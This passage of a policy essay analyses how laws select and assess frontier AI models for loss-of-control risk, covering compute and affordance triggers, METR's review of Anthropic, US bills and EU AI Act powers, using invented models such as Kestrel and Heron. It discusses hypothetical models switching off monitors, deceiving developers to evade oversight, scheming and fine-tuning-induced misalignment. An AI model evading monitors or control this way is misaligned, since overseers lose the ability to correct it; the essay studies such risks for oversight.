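Hooker objects that a compute count describes a single model, while the risk depends on the whole system, including the tools and other models it works with. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that hundreds of small models running in parallel are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train. An affordance trigger would address this by starting the duties when a model had wide permissions or ran in large numbers. A simple version might apply when a developer let a model change training code without human approval, or ran more than 100 copies with access to the developer's computing cluster.

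Wren would meet both conditions. Because Larkfield chooses to give Wren this access, the law could require an assessment first, and the testers would know which setting to reproduce. But no assessment would come first if a model got access that nobody meant to give it, for example by finding a password, and this is one of the most important cases for a loss-of-control rule to cover.

These limits are also easy to get around. Larkfield could run 99 copies, or have an engineer approve 500 of Wren's changes an hour without reading them. Outsiders would need the company's internal records to notice either. If Larkfield published Wren's parameters, thousands of users would each decide what Wren could do.

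Ball and Ramakrishnan argue against regulating uses of AI partly because users can rarely detect dangerous properties that a model acquired in training. A hospital that gave an agent control of its network would have this problem, so the duty to assess disposition should stay with the developer. An agent's permissions are not evidence of its disposition, but they indicate how much harm a bad disposition could do. Reducing those permissions could limit the harm without requiring anyone to measure disposition.

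### What existing laws have borrowed

The triggers select different models, as a third invented model, Finch, illustrates. A start-up with $20 million to spend trained Finch on a larger model's outputs, using 3×10^24 FLOP in total. Finch completes 15 of the 40 self-copying tasks, and Wren completes four.

| Model | More than 10^25 FLOP | Developer spends over $1 billion | Completes ten of 40 tasks | Changes training code without approval |
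|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron, sold as a chat assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes, if skilled testers examine it | No |
| Wren, used only inside Larkfield | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Finch, sold by a start-up | No | No | Yes | Depends on its customers |

A law can join several triggers with "or", which covers more models, or with "and", which covers fewer. The EU uses "or", since the Commission can also designate models below the compute threshold, based partly on their capabilities or access to tools. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that a developer may therefore not avoid the Act by training a small model on a larger one's outputs, since benchmarks can also show high-impact capabilities. Finch could be designated on that basis if someone brought it to the Commission's attention. This approach gives developers less certainty. Rosenthal-Larrea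 and Finn criticize FLOP thresholds, but they think a qualitative test with several parts would leave companies too unsure whether the law applied to them.

California's SB 53 imposes full duties only on developers that meet both a compute test and a revenue test. The revenue test applies to the company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend, but adding it to the compute test only reduces the number of developers with full duties. The Framework covers a company's internal practice, but only for catastrophic risks from models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would not cover Wren. Requiring developers to meet only one of the two tests would not fix this, because a supermarket chain with $500 million in revenue would then count as a large AI developer. California would have to replace revenue with spending on AI and extend the duties to the smaller models that a covered company uses.

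## Who should assess, and who should decide

Whichever trigger a law uses, someone has to assess the selected models, and someone has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. SB 53 leaves both jobs to the developer. Other designs have outsiders check the developer's work, and a few let a public authority run the tests or refuse a release. The jobs could also be split, with an outsider doing all the testing and the developer deciding whether to accept the risk.

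### Leaving it to the developer

The developer knows most about its own model. Larkfield's staff, for example, chose the rewards that shaped Kestrel and can read records of how it behaves in daily use. An inspector might need months to learn as much. Assessment methods are also immature, so a regulator that prescribed a test today might force everyone to keep using a bad one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench policies that don't work and waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. According to the report, SB 53 eases the dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use.

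Disclosure can bring out awkward facts. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and revealed an unreleased model that it has no plans to sell, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company also admitted that filters against helping with biological weapons had not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months. A company that only wanted to reassure people would have left that out. But the gap had closed in April, four months before the public learned of it, so the public had no chance to press for a fix.

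Anthropic also presented its case on misalignment as a series of claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and then listed ways the case could fail. Critics can challenge a particular claim, which they can't do if a company only announces that its model is safe.

The expert group that Governor Newsom commissioned recommended independent verification in addition to disclosure. Its 2025 report cited the tobacco industry as a warning of how companies can distort public understanding. Supporters of SB 53 call this approach "trust but verify", and Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen the verification part.

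Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. It makes four complaints:

- Nobody routinely checks whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.
- The law sets no minimum for those commitments, and a company can drop one by publishing a new policy.
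- A federal copy would be hard to update, because Congress can take years to amend a law even when most people agree on the change.
- If a company finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model it has already released, SB 53 doesn't require it to reduce that risk.

The second complaint is slightly overstated. The group suggests that a company could lawfully announce that it does essentially nothing about these risks, but a Framework has to cover ten topics. The complaint is still mostly right, because Larkfield's Framework is thin but apparently lawful. The third complaint is a reason not to copy SB 53 in Washington, but it is weaker in California, where the legislature passes hundreds of bills a year.

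In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen went further, asking for the government to set binding safety standards and for independent audits to be mandatory. They note that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

### Why an honest developer may still take too much risk

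A developer has reasons to find its own model acceptable. Its staff have worked on the model for months, competitors are close, and many judgements in an assessment are open to argument. An outside check on the evidence helps with these pressures, but not if the company and everyone else would weigh the same evidence differently.

Suppose Larkfield is worth $20 billion, and its testers and outside experts agree that Kestrel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of evading control and causing $100 billion of damage. A six-week delay would remove the fault and cost Larkfield $90 million in lost sales. The expected damage is $100 million, so the delay is worth it for society as a whole. But Larkfield can't lose more than the $20 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $20 million, and releasing Kestrel now is the profitable choice. (A regulator would also have to count what customers lose by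 waiting, which could change the answer.)

An auditor could stop Larkfield from claiming the risk is 1 in 100,000, but an accurate figure may not change the decision as long as Larkfield makes it. Liability would make Larkfield pay for the damage only up to the value of the company. Even so, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, argues that liability for severe harms would give a developer's other obligations consequences, and that turning this principle into a workable standard is the hardest part.

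### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has provided the best-documented case of an outsider correcting a developer's assessment. It corrected Anthropic's assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Such a speed-up matters for loss of control because people have less time to find a bad disposition in a model that is already helping to build the next one.

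Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for AI speeding up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace.

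METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

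METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The correction is modest, but it matters because 1.97 is so close to the threshold of two that a small change may mean the company has crossed it. Nobody could have made the correction from the public report alone.

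METR had also criticized Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026, concluding in its review that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

The November work took few resources by industry standards. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts it at the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free, mostly to analyse data. The resources required are therefore a weak objection to this kind of review, but delay is a better one, because METR published its correction almost four months after the date the report covered.

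Secrecy was the more serious problem. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose the redactions and say whether a finding depended on the missing material. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the longer study published alongside the review, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing material included METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Readers could see METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but could not check much of the reasoning behind it.

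Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers go faster. This explanation is self-interested but not unreasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger that METR was studying. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions and suggests that Congress should demand the full version. Letting a public body read the evidence in confidence would address Anthropic's concern better than publishing or redacting it.

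METR had no power to decide anything. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic itself announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR may deserve some of the credit, but Anthropic had already warned investors, in the same week that METR published, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The review also mostly left disposition unexamined. METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models. A separate, much lighter METR review covered misalignment, the part of Anthropic's report closest to loss of control. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR expects better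 terms in future. Still, an outsider who sees only the developer's account can't find behaviour that the developer missed, even if they can find gaps in the argument.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

Anthropic voluntarily gave METR access, which a company with more to hide might refuse. A law could make audits compulsory, but someone would still have to choose the auditor. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that AI safety claims currently rest on tests by the company or by vendors it has selected. The proposed clearinghouse would accredit evaluators and help fund them so that they depend less on the companies they examine.

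The FRONTIER Act takes a market approach. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after publishing the much longer draft it was based on. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, the government would license private "independent verification organisations" to monitor developers continuously and report at least twice a year to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

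The Examiner argues against having CAISI run the tests because the right tests don't exist yet and nobody can say how much testing is enough. Several verifiers could try different methods and improve them faster than an agency could. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that backs the bill, calls for a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

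Outcomes are a poor way to judge verifiers that assess models for loss of control. Suppose a lenient verifier approves 20 models in a year, each with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe as Kestrel. There is a 98% chance that none of them causes one, which would leave the verifier with a perfect record. Developers who can choose among verifiers also have a reason to prefer it to a slower, stricter rival. Licensing verifiers would help only if the government checked the quality of their audits, perhaps by repeating a few.

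The original draft behind the bill also had gaps in coverage. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that large developers would have had audits twice a year, while smaller ones would only have published reports and disclosed incidents. A well-funded company with no revenue, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, could have escaped the audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft covered catastrophes that build up over several incidents, which the state laws don't. But the draft left out a kind of reportable incident that the state laws include, in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, even though such deception is among the most useful warnings of a bad disposition.

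Whether to override state law was a larger dispute. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but harmful overall because of its sweeping override of state laws. The July bill still overrode new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which supported the bill. Trahan's revised December version no longer overrides stronger state laws, but Obernolte is not a formal sponsor.

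In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, companies promised to bring in outside auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire them. The companies will therefore hire their own auditors, and because the accord is voluntary, a bad audit has no fixed legal consequence.

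### Testing by the government

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed government testing in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same compute threshold California uses, but without California's revenue test. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to submit these models to a new Department of Energy programme before putting them on the market. The department would run adversarial tests, some classified, and report on risks including loss of control. A developer that released a model without complying would face penalties of at least $1 million a day, according to the security company ObjectSecurity.

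That daily fine is as large as California's maximum for a whole violation. But as ObjectSecurity describes the bill, it penalises developers for not taking part and doesn't require them to pass. If the tests showed Kestrel switching off its monitor in 3% of runs, the department would report this, and Larkfield could apparently still release the model.

The bill treats testing as preparation for a stricter law. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. According to the bill's text on Congress.wiki, the plan must analyse what the tests found about self-replication and "scheming behaviors", in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them, and recommend standards, certification and licensing. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a sympathetic analysis from a research institute that fears superintelligent AI, notes that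 even nationalisation is among the options. Choosing the rules after a year of tests partly answers the complaint that methods are immature, though AI now changes a lot in a year. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation in September 2026.

### The December 2026 bills

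Three newer proposals would let the government block a dangerous model. Hashim and colleagues compare Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. They divide the work differently:

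| Proposal | Who is selected | Who tests | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Department of Energy | A report, and evidence for a permanent law |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | Independent verification organisations | The government can block the model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
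| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Independent verification organisations | No approval, so no release |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers, including for internal use | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block release |
| White House accord | Companies that agree to take part | Auditors the companies hire | Nothing fixed in law |

The MONITOR Act separates testing from deciding most clearly, since private verifiers would examine a model and the government would decide whether to approve it. Requiring approval changes what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If nobody can tell whether Kestrel's 3% is a harmless quirk or a sign of something worse, Larkfield may release the model under SB 53 but would have to wait under the MONITOR Act. Because the risk is so hard to measure, whether release is allowed by default may matter more than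 the quality of any one test.

Requiring an agency's approval delays releases. An agency that took three months to review each model would hold back harmless ones too, and officials may be too cautious, because the public will blame them for a disaster but seldom for a useful product that arrives late. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that approval is only as strong as the agency's ability to keep up with every frontier release. An overloaded agency would either delay every model or approve some it had barely examined.

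The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as release. They would presumably see much of what Anthropic redacted from METR's study. The institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry, because there are only about five frontier developers. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three bills. It would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. These powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

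In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors say they are still seeking comments on the text. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most of the act would take 18 months to start. None of these bills is law, and any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

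### Capture and secrecy in Washington

A public authority can lose its independence too. CAISI, which the administration now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, belongs to the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If CAISI could refuse releases, a president could use that power to punish one company or to hurry another's model through. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would make this harder.

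Industry can influence the rules before any agency exists. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

The small number of experts creates another conflict, because a regulator and the companies it supervises will be hiring from the same group. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, Tino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, Dean Ball is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen is at the California office that receives companies' risk summaries. These jobs don't show that anyone's judgement was biased.

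Government access can also leave the public uninformed. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, described a federal process for agreeing on safety measures with AI companies. The details of that process were largely confidential. Officials may see more than METR could publish, but if the process is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether officials used the information well. An agency could publish what it examined, what it concluded and how confident it was without giving away many trade secrets.

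### Europe's middle course

The EU leaves the assessment to the provider but gives a public authority the power to intervene. Larkfield doesn't need permission to sell Heron in Europe. If the AI Office distrusts Larkfield's Model Report, it can use powers that the AI Act gives the European Commission:

- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information is insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access to the model and its source code.
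- Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that the testing has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under Article 101, it can impose the fines of up to 3% of turnover.

These powers took effect in August. As Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can fine a company for refusing a request for information, so it can get answers without first proving that a model is dangerous. It has since made inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic.

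Suppose Larkfield reports that Heron switched off its monitor in 3% of simulated runs and judges this acceptable. The Office could ask for the records of those runs, repeat the test under different conditions, and then require Larkfield to add separate monitoring. This approach avoids delaying every model to stop a few. But Heron could stay on sale throughout, and the Office would have to find the problem and justify acting on it. Under a licensing system, Larkfield would have to make its case before selling Heron.

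The Office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office's powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR spent about 27 person-weeks studying a single question at Anthropic, and that study didn't include testing the models. If 30 models crossed the EU threshold in a year and the Office spent that long on each of the Code's four mandatory risks for every model, it would need roughly 3,300 person-weeks. Thirty-six people working 44 weeks a year provide about 1,600. The Office can hire outside experts, but it will have to choose which assessments to examine closely and accept most of the others based on their documentation.

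The power to recall a model also has limits. If Larkfield had published Heron's parameters, the Commission could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded. If Larkfield had kept them private, a recall would take Heron off the European market, but Larkfield's engineers in America could still use it to write code.

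## Which models does a compute threshold miss?

The number of models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is growing much faster than the AI Office's team of 36 evaluators is likely to grow. Developers also keep finding ways to build capable models below the threshold. The threshold can therefore select more models than the team can assess while missing some that need assessment.

### How many models are above the thresholds

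*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 forecast by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26. Kumar and Manning project the total compute used for training each year, divide it among models of different sizes based on past patterns, and count the models above each threshold.

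The research institute Epoch AI made a separate forecast for the higher threshold. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the researchers first project the largest training run of each year from spending, chip performance and training time. They then assume that other models will use smaller shares of that amount, roughly as they have since 2010. The results depend heavily on how much companies spend and how many of them keep up with the leader:

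| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | New models in 2030 within a factor of ten of the largest | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | About 80 | 528 |

These figures leave out obscure models and count a model and its later post-trained versions as one. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, are a single entry. A law that treated each version as a separate model would cover more models.

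It is uncertain how many models exceed a given compute threshold. Epoch AI's named list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as precise and calls ten speculative. Of the 25 models with a compute figure, two exceed 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is more speculative. Three of the 33 are video generators, which a 10^25 threshold would select even though they probably add little to the risk of loss of control.

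An outsider often can't tell whether a model close to the threshold is covered. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI often estimates a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. On models with known compute, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, it gave 1.5×10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, but the true figure was 7.9×10^24, which is below it.

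### Why a fixed threshold selects more models each year

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. At that growth rate, a fixed threshold falls another factor of ten behind the frontier every 17 months.

Suppose that each year developers release 10 models trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute, 20 with between a hundredth and a tenth, and 40 with between a thousandth and a hundredth. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run selects 10 models a year. If the threshold stays fixed while the largest run grows tenfold every 17 months, the annual number selected rises to 30 after 17 months and 70 after 34 months, even though developers release the same number of models. A threshold that rises in proportion to the largest run continues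 to select 10 a year.

In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, a moving threshold of this kind would select 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. That would be a much easier workload to plan for, but it stays steady only if a few companies continue to dominate the largest training runs. In Epoch AI's aggressive scenario, a moving threshold would select 56 models in 2030.

Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, distinguish two purposes for a threshold. If regulators want to learn what is coming, they need to examine the first models at each new level, which a moving threshold allows. If they want to cover every model with a certain capability, they have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Regulators concerned with loss of control have reason to do both, because even if the first model able to escape control behaves well,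 a later one might not.

### How a capable model can stay below the threshold

Better training methods are the most straightforward way for a capable model to stay below a compute threshold. Meta used 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train the largest Llama 3 model, which it released in July 2024. Five months later DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Estimating its training compute as 6 × parameters per token × training tokens gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's figure and a third of the EU threshold. Yet DeepSeek-V3 beat the Llama model on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report.

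Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^25 about 27 months later. Their range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the delay could be anywhere from about 17 to 47 months.

Efficiency also affects how the top models rank. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, it didn't do markedly better in assessments than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

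Distillation lets a developer copy ability from a stronger model with little additional compute. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples produced with the help of its stronger model, R1. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples, the model solved only 47%. Alibaba had used about 3.5×10^24 FLOP to train the original Qwen model, and distillation added well under 1%.

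Erben and colleagues would count the compute a teacher model uses to guide a student during training, but not the compute used to train the teacher, because nobody can work out how much of the teacher's training ended up as ability in the student. They would also leave out the compute used to generate text that could train any model, although they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data among the things to count. The Commission doesn't count the teacher's training either, so a company could, as Fenwick describes, train a teacher above the threshold, never offer it in the EU, and sell only the student there.

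A model can also improve after training if it uses more computation on each answer, and this computation doesn't count as training. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 examples. They then made it reason for longer by preventing it from stopping and adding the word "Wait". This raised its AIME score from 50% to 57% with no further change to its parameters.

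The same computation does count if its results are used in training. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which learned by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP, about 540 times the 10^11 FLOP used to train on that move. They would count both, because the moves trained the network. An identical search would not count if the finished program ran it against a human opponent.

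Finally, a developer can combine several models. In 2024, researchers had six openly available models improve on one another's answers, and Fenwick reports that the combination beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of answer quality. Each of the six was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would not add up the compute of models that work together, because they think such a group seldom has abilities that its members lack. That seems reasonable for answering questions, but less so for long tasks in which models divide up the work and check each other, because they might catch mistakes that would have made a single model fail.

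When a developer combines existing models into a mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the compute of the component that used the most. A developer could therefore join ten models trained with 9×10^24 FLOP each and report 9×10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, although training all ten took 9×10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recognise that developers could hide compute this way, but they have seen no evidence that doing so is common or efficient, and they would change the rule if such evidence appeared.

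### A modification too small to notice

The EU normally treats a modified model as new only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A far smaller modification can change how an already assessed model behaves, so this rule can miss models that no longer behave as they did when they were assessed.

Take a model with 32 billion parameters and fine-tune it on 6,000 examples of about 300 tokens each. That is 1.8 million tokens, so the compute is:

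6 × 32 billion × 1.8 million ≈ 3.5×10^17 FLOP

One Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its rated speed would finish this fine-tuning run in about 15 minutes. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the one-third limit is 3.3×10^24 FLOP, about ten million times the compute used in the run. Fine-tuning Larkfield's Heron, which has 300 billion parameters, on the same examples would take 3.2×10^18 FLOP, about four million times below the limit.

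A run of this size can change a model's disposition. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and several open models, including one with 32 billion parameters, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. Some of the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

The EU's compute test would not detect such a change. The company that made the change would have no reason to consider itself the provider of a new model, so it would not notify the Commission or assess the model for loss of control. The changed model might still count as new if it had a dangerous new disposition, because the compute test is only a rough guide to whether systemic risk has changed significantly. But the company would have to test the model's behaviour to find this out, and the compute test gives it no reason to do so.

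Small amounts of compute cause a similar problem when the original developer adds up its training compute. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. One of their examples is Tülu 405B, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama. Training it on people's preferences between answers took about 5×10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the total. They acknowledge that steps this small can strengthen capabilities relevant to systemic risk, and they would let the regulator ask for details. A study in the Joint Research Centre's collection proposes using changes in behaviour to decide whether a modified model counts as new. Behaviour is more closely related to the danger than compute is, but measuring it requires someone to test the model.

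### How much the gaps matter for loss of control

The strongest models of late 2026 almost certainly exceed the EU threshold and very probably California's, because Grok-3 had passed both by February 2025. At first, leading models exceeded California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP only narrowly or not at all. Epoch AI's 2025 list puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25 FLOP and Claude Sonnet 4 at 5×10^25. But if only the most capable models could escape human control, the first one able to do so should be above both thresholds.

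A compute threshold could miss later models that match an earlier model's capabilities with less compute. Suppose the first model able to escape control takes 5×10^26 FLOP to train, as much as Grok 4. If the compute needed to match it halves every eight months, another developer could do so below California's threshold after about 19 months and below the EU's after about 45. Equally capable models would therefore face assessment for roughly two years longer under the EU's lower threshold.

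Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, this would have cut the number of covered models from 33 to between two and ten, depending on how many of the eight models without a compute figure exceed the new threshold. The AI Office could have examined those few properly, but the rule would no longer have covered most of the models just behind the leaders.

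Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, lets models below the compute threshold match the capabilities of those above it sooner. The teacher's assessment is not a reliable guide to the student's behavior, because a student that reproduces its teacher's answers on mathematics problems may still behave differently when someone tries to shut it down.

Extra computation at the time of use seems less worrying for models below the threshold. A model that needs thousands of times the normal computation to do something dangerous can do it only while it has access to a large cluster. If it escaped, it would have to find that much computing power elsewhere, and the owners of the chips might notice. The same applies to a large group of small models. However, the developer might provide the cluster, in which case the model would have the computing power before anyone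 considered it dangerous.

Modified models are probably the most serious gap for loss of control, because modification can directly change the disposition of one of the strongest models. It requires access to the model's parameters or to a fine-tuning service, so the original provider can limit the risk by restricting both. Lowering the compute threshold would not be a practical solution, because a threshold low enough to catch a run of 10^17 FLOP would also catch a huge number of harmless runs.

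### Updating the thresholds

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the EU threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend the deadline by three more months. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators of high-impact capabilities, so it need not rely on compute alone.

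Deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold is difficult. Erben and colleagues point out that more efficient training is a reason to lower it, while limited staff and society's growing ability to cope with models of a given strength are reasons to raise it. They suggest reviewing the threshold regularly and tying it to the frontier, for example by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run is Grok 4's, the threshold would be 5×10^25 FLOP.

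In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year and gave work on the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which describes an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Experts and EU governments had also urged an update by April, Bertuzzi reported. These priorities do not help identify models below the threshold, because the Commission has to designate those models using the criteria, not the compute figure.

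The European Commission has given some indication of how it would use that power. It says the level of autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for models that run AI agents, though it calls its views on agents preliminary. Finch, the invented start-up's model, can copy itself in some tests, so it is a more plausible candidate than DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model, whose AIME score is little evidence of autonomy.

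The Commission still has to learn that such a model exists. The scientific panel that can alert it has 60 independent experts, but had only recently held its first meeting at the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other providers' models. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office prefers to supervise through "technical compliance dialogues". These mainly involve providers of the most advanced models, so they are unlikely to bring up a start-up's small model.

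Erben and colleagues suggest a more systematic check, looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. They intend it to catch false reports, but Qwen-2.5 72B shows that an honest developer can produce the same pattern by training efficiently. That would make the check more useful for loss of control, because a regulator has reason to look at both misreported and efficiently trained models.

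California's Department of Technology must complete its first annual review of SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027, taking into account thresholds in federal law and international standards. Under SB 53, definitions should preferably be simple, verifiable and usable before training, which is a reason to keep a compute threshold even if the number changes.

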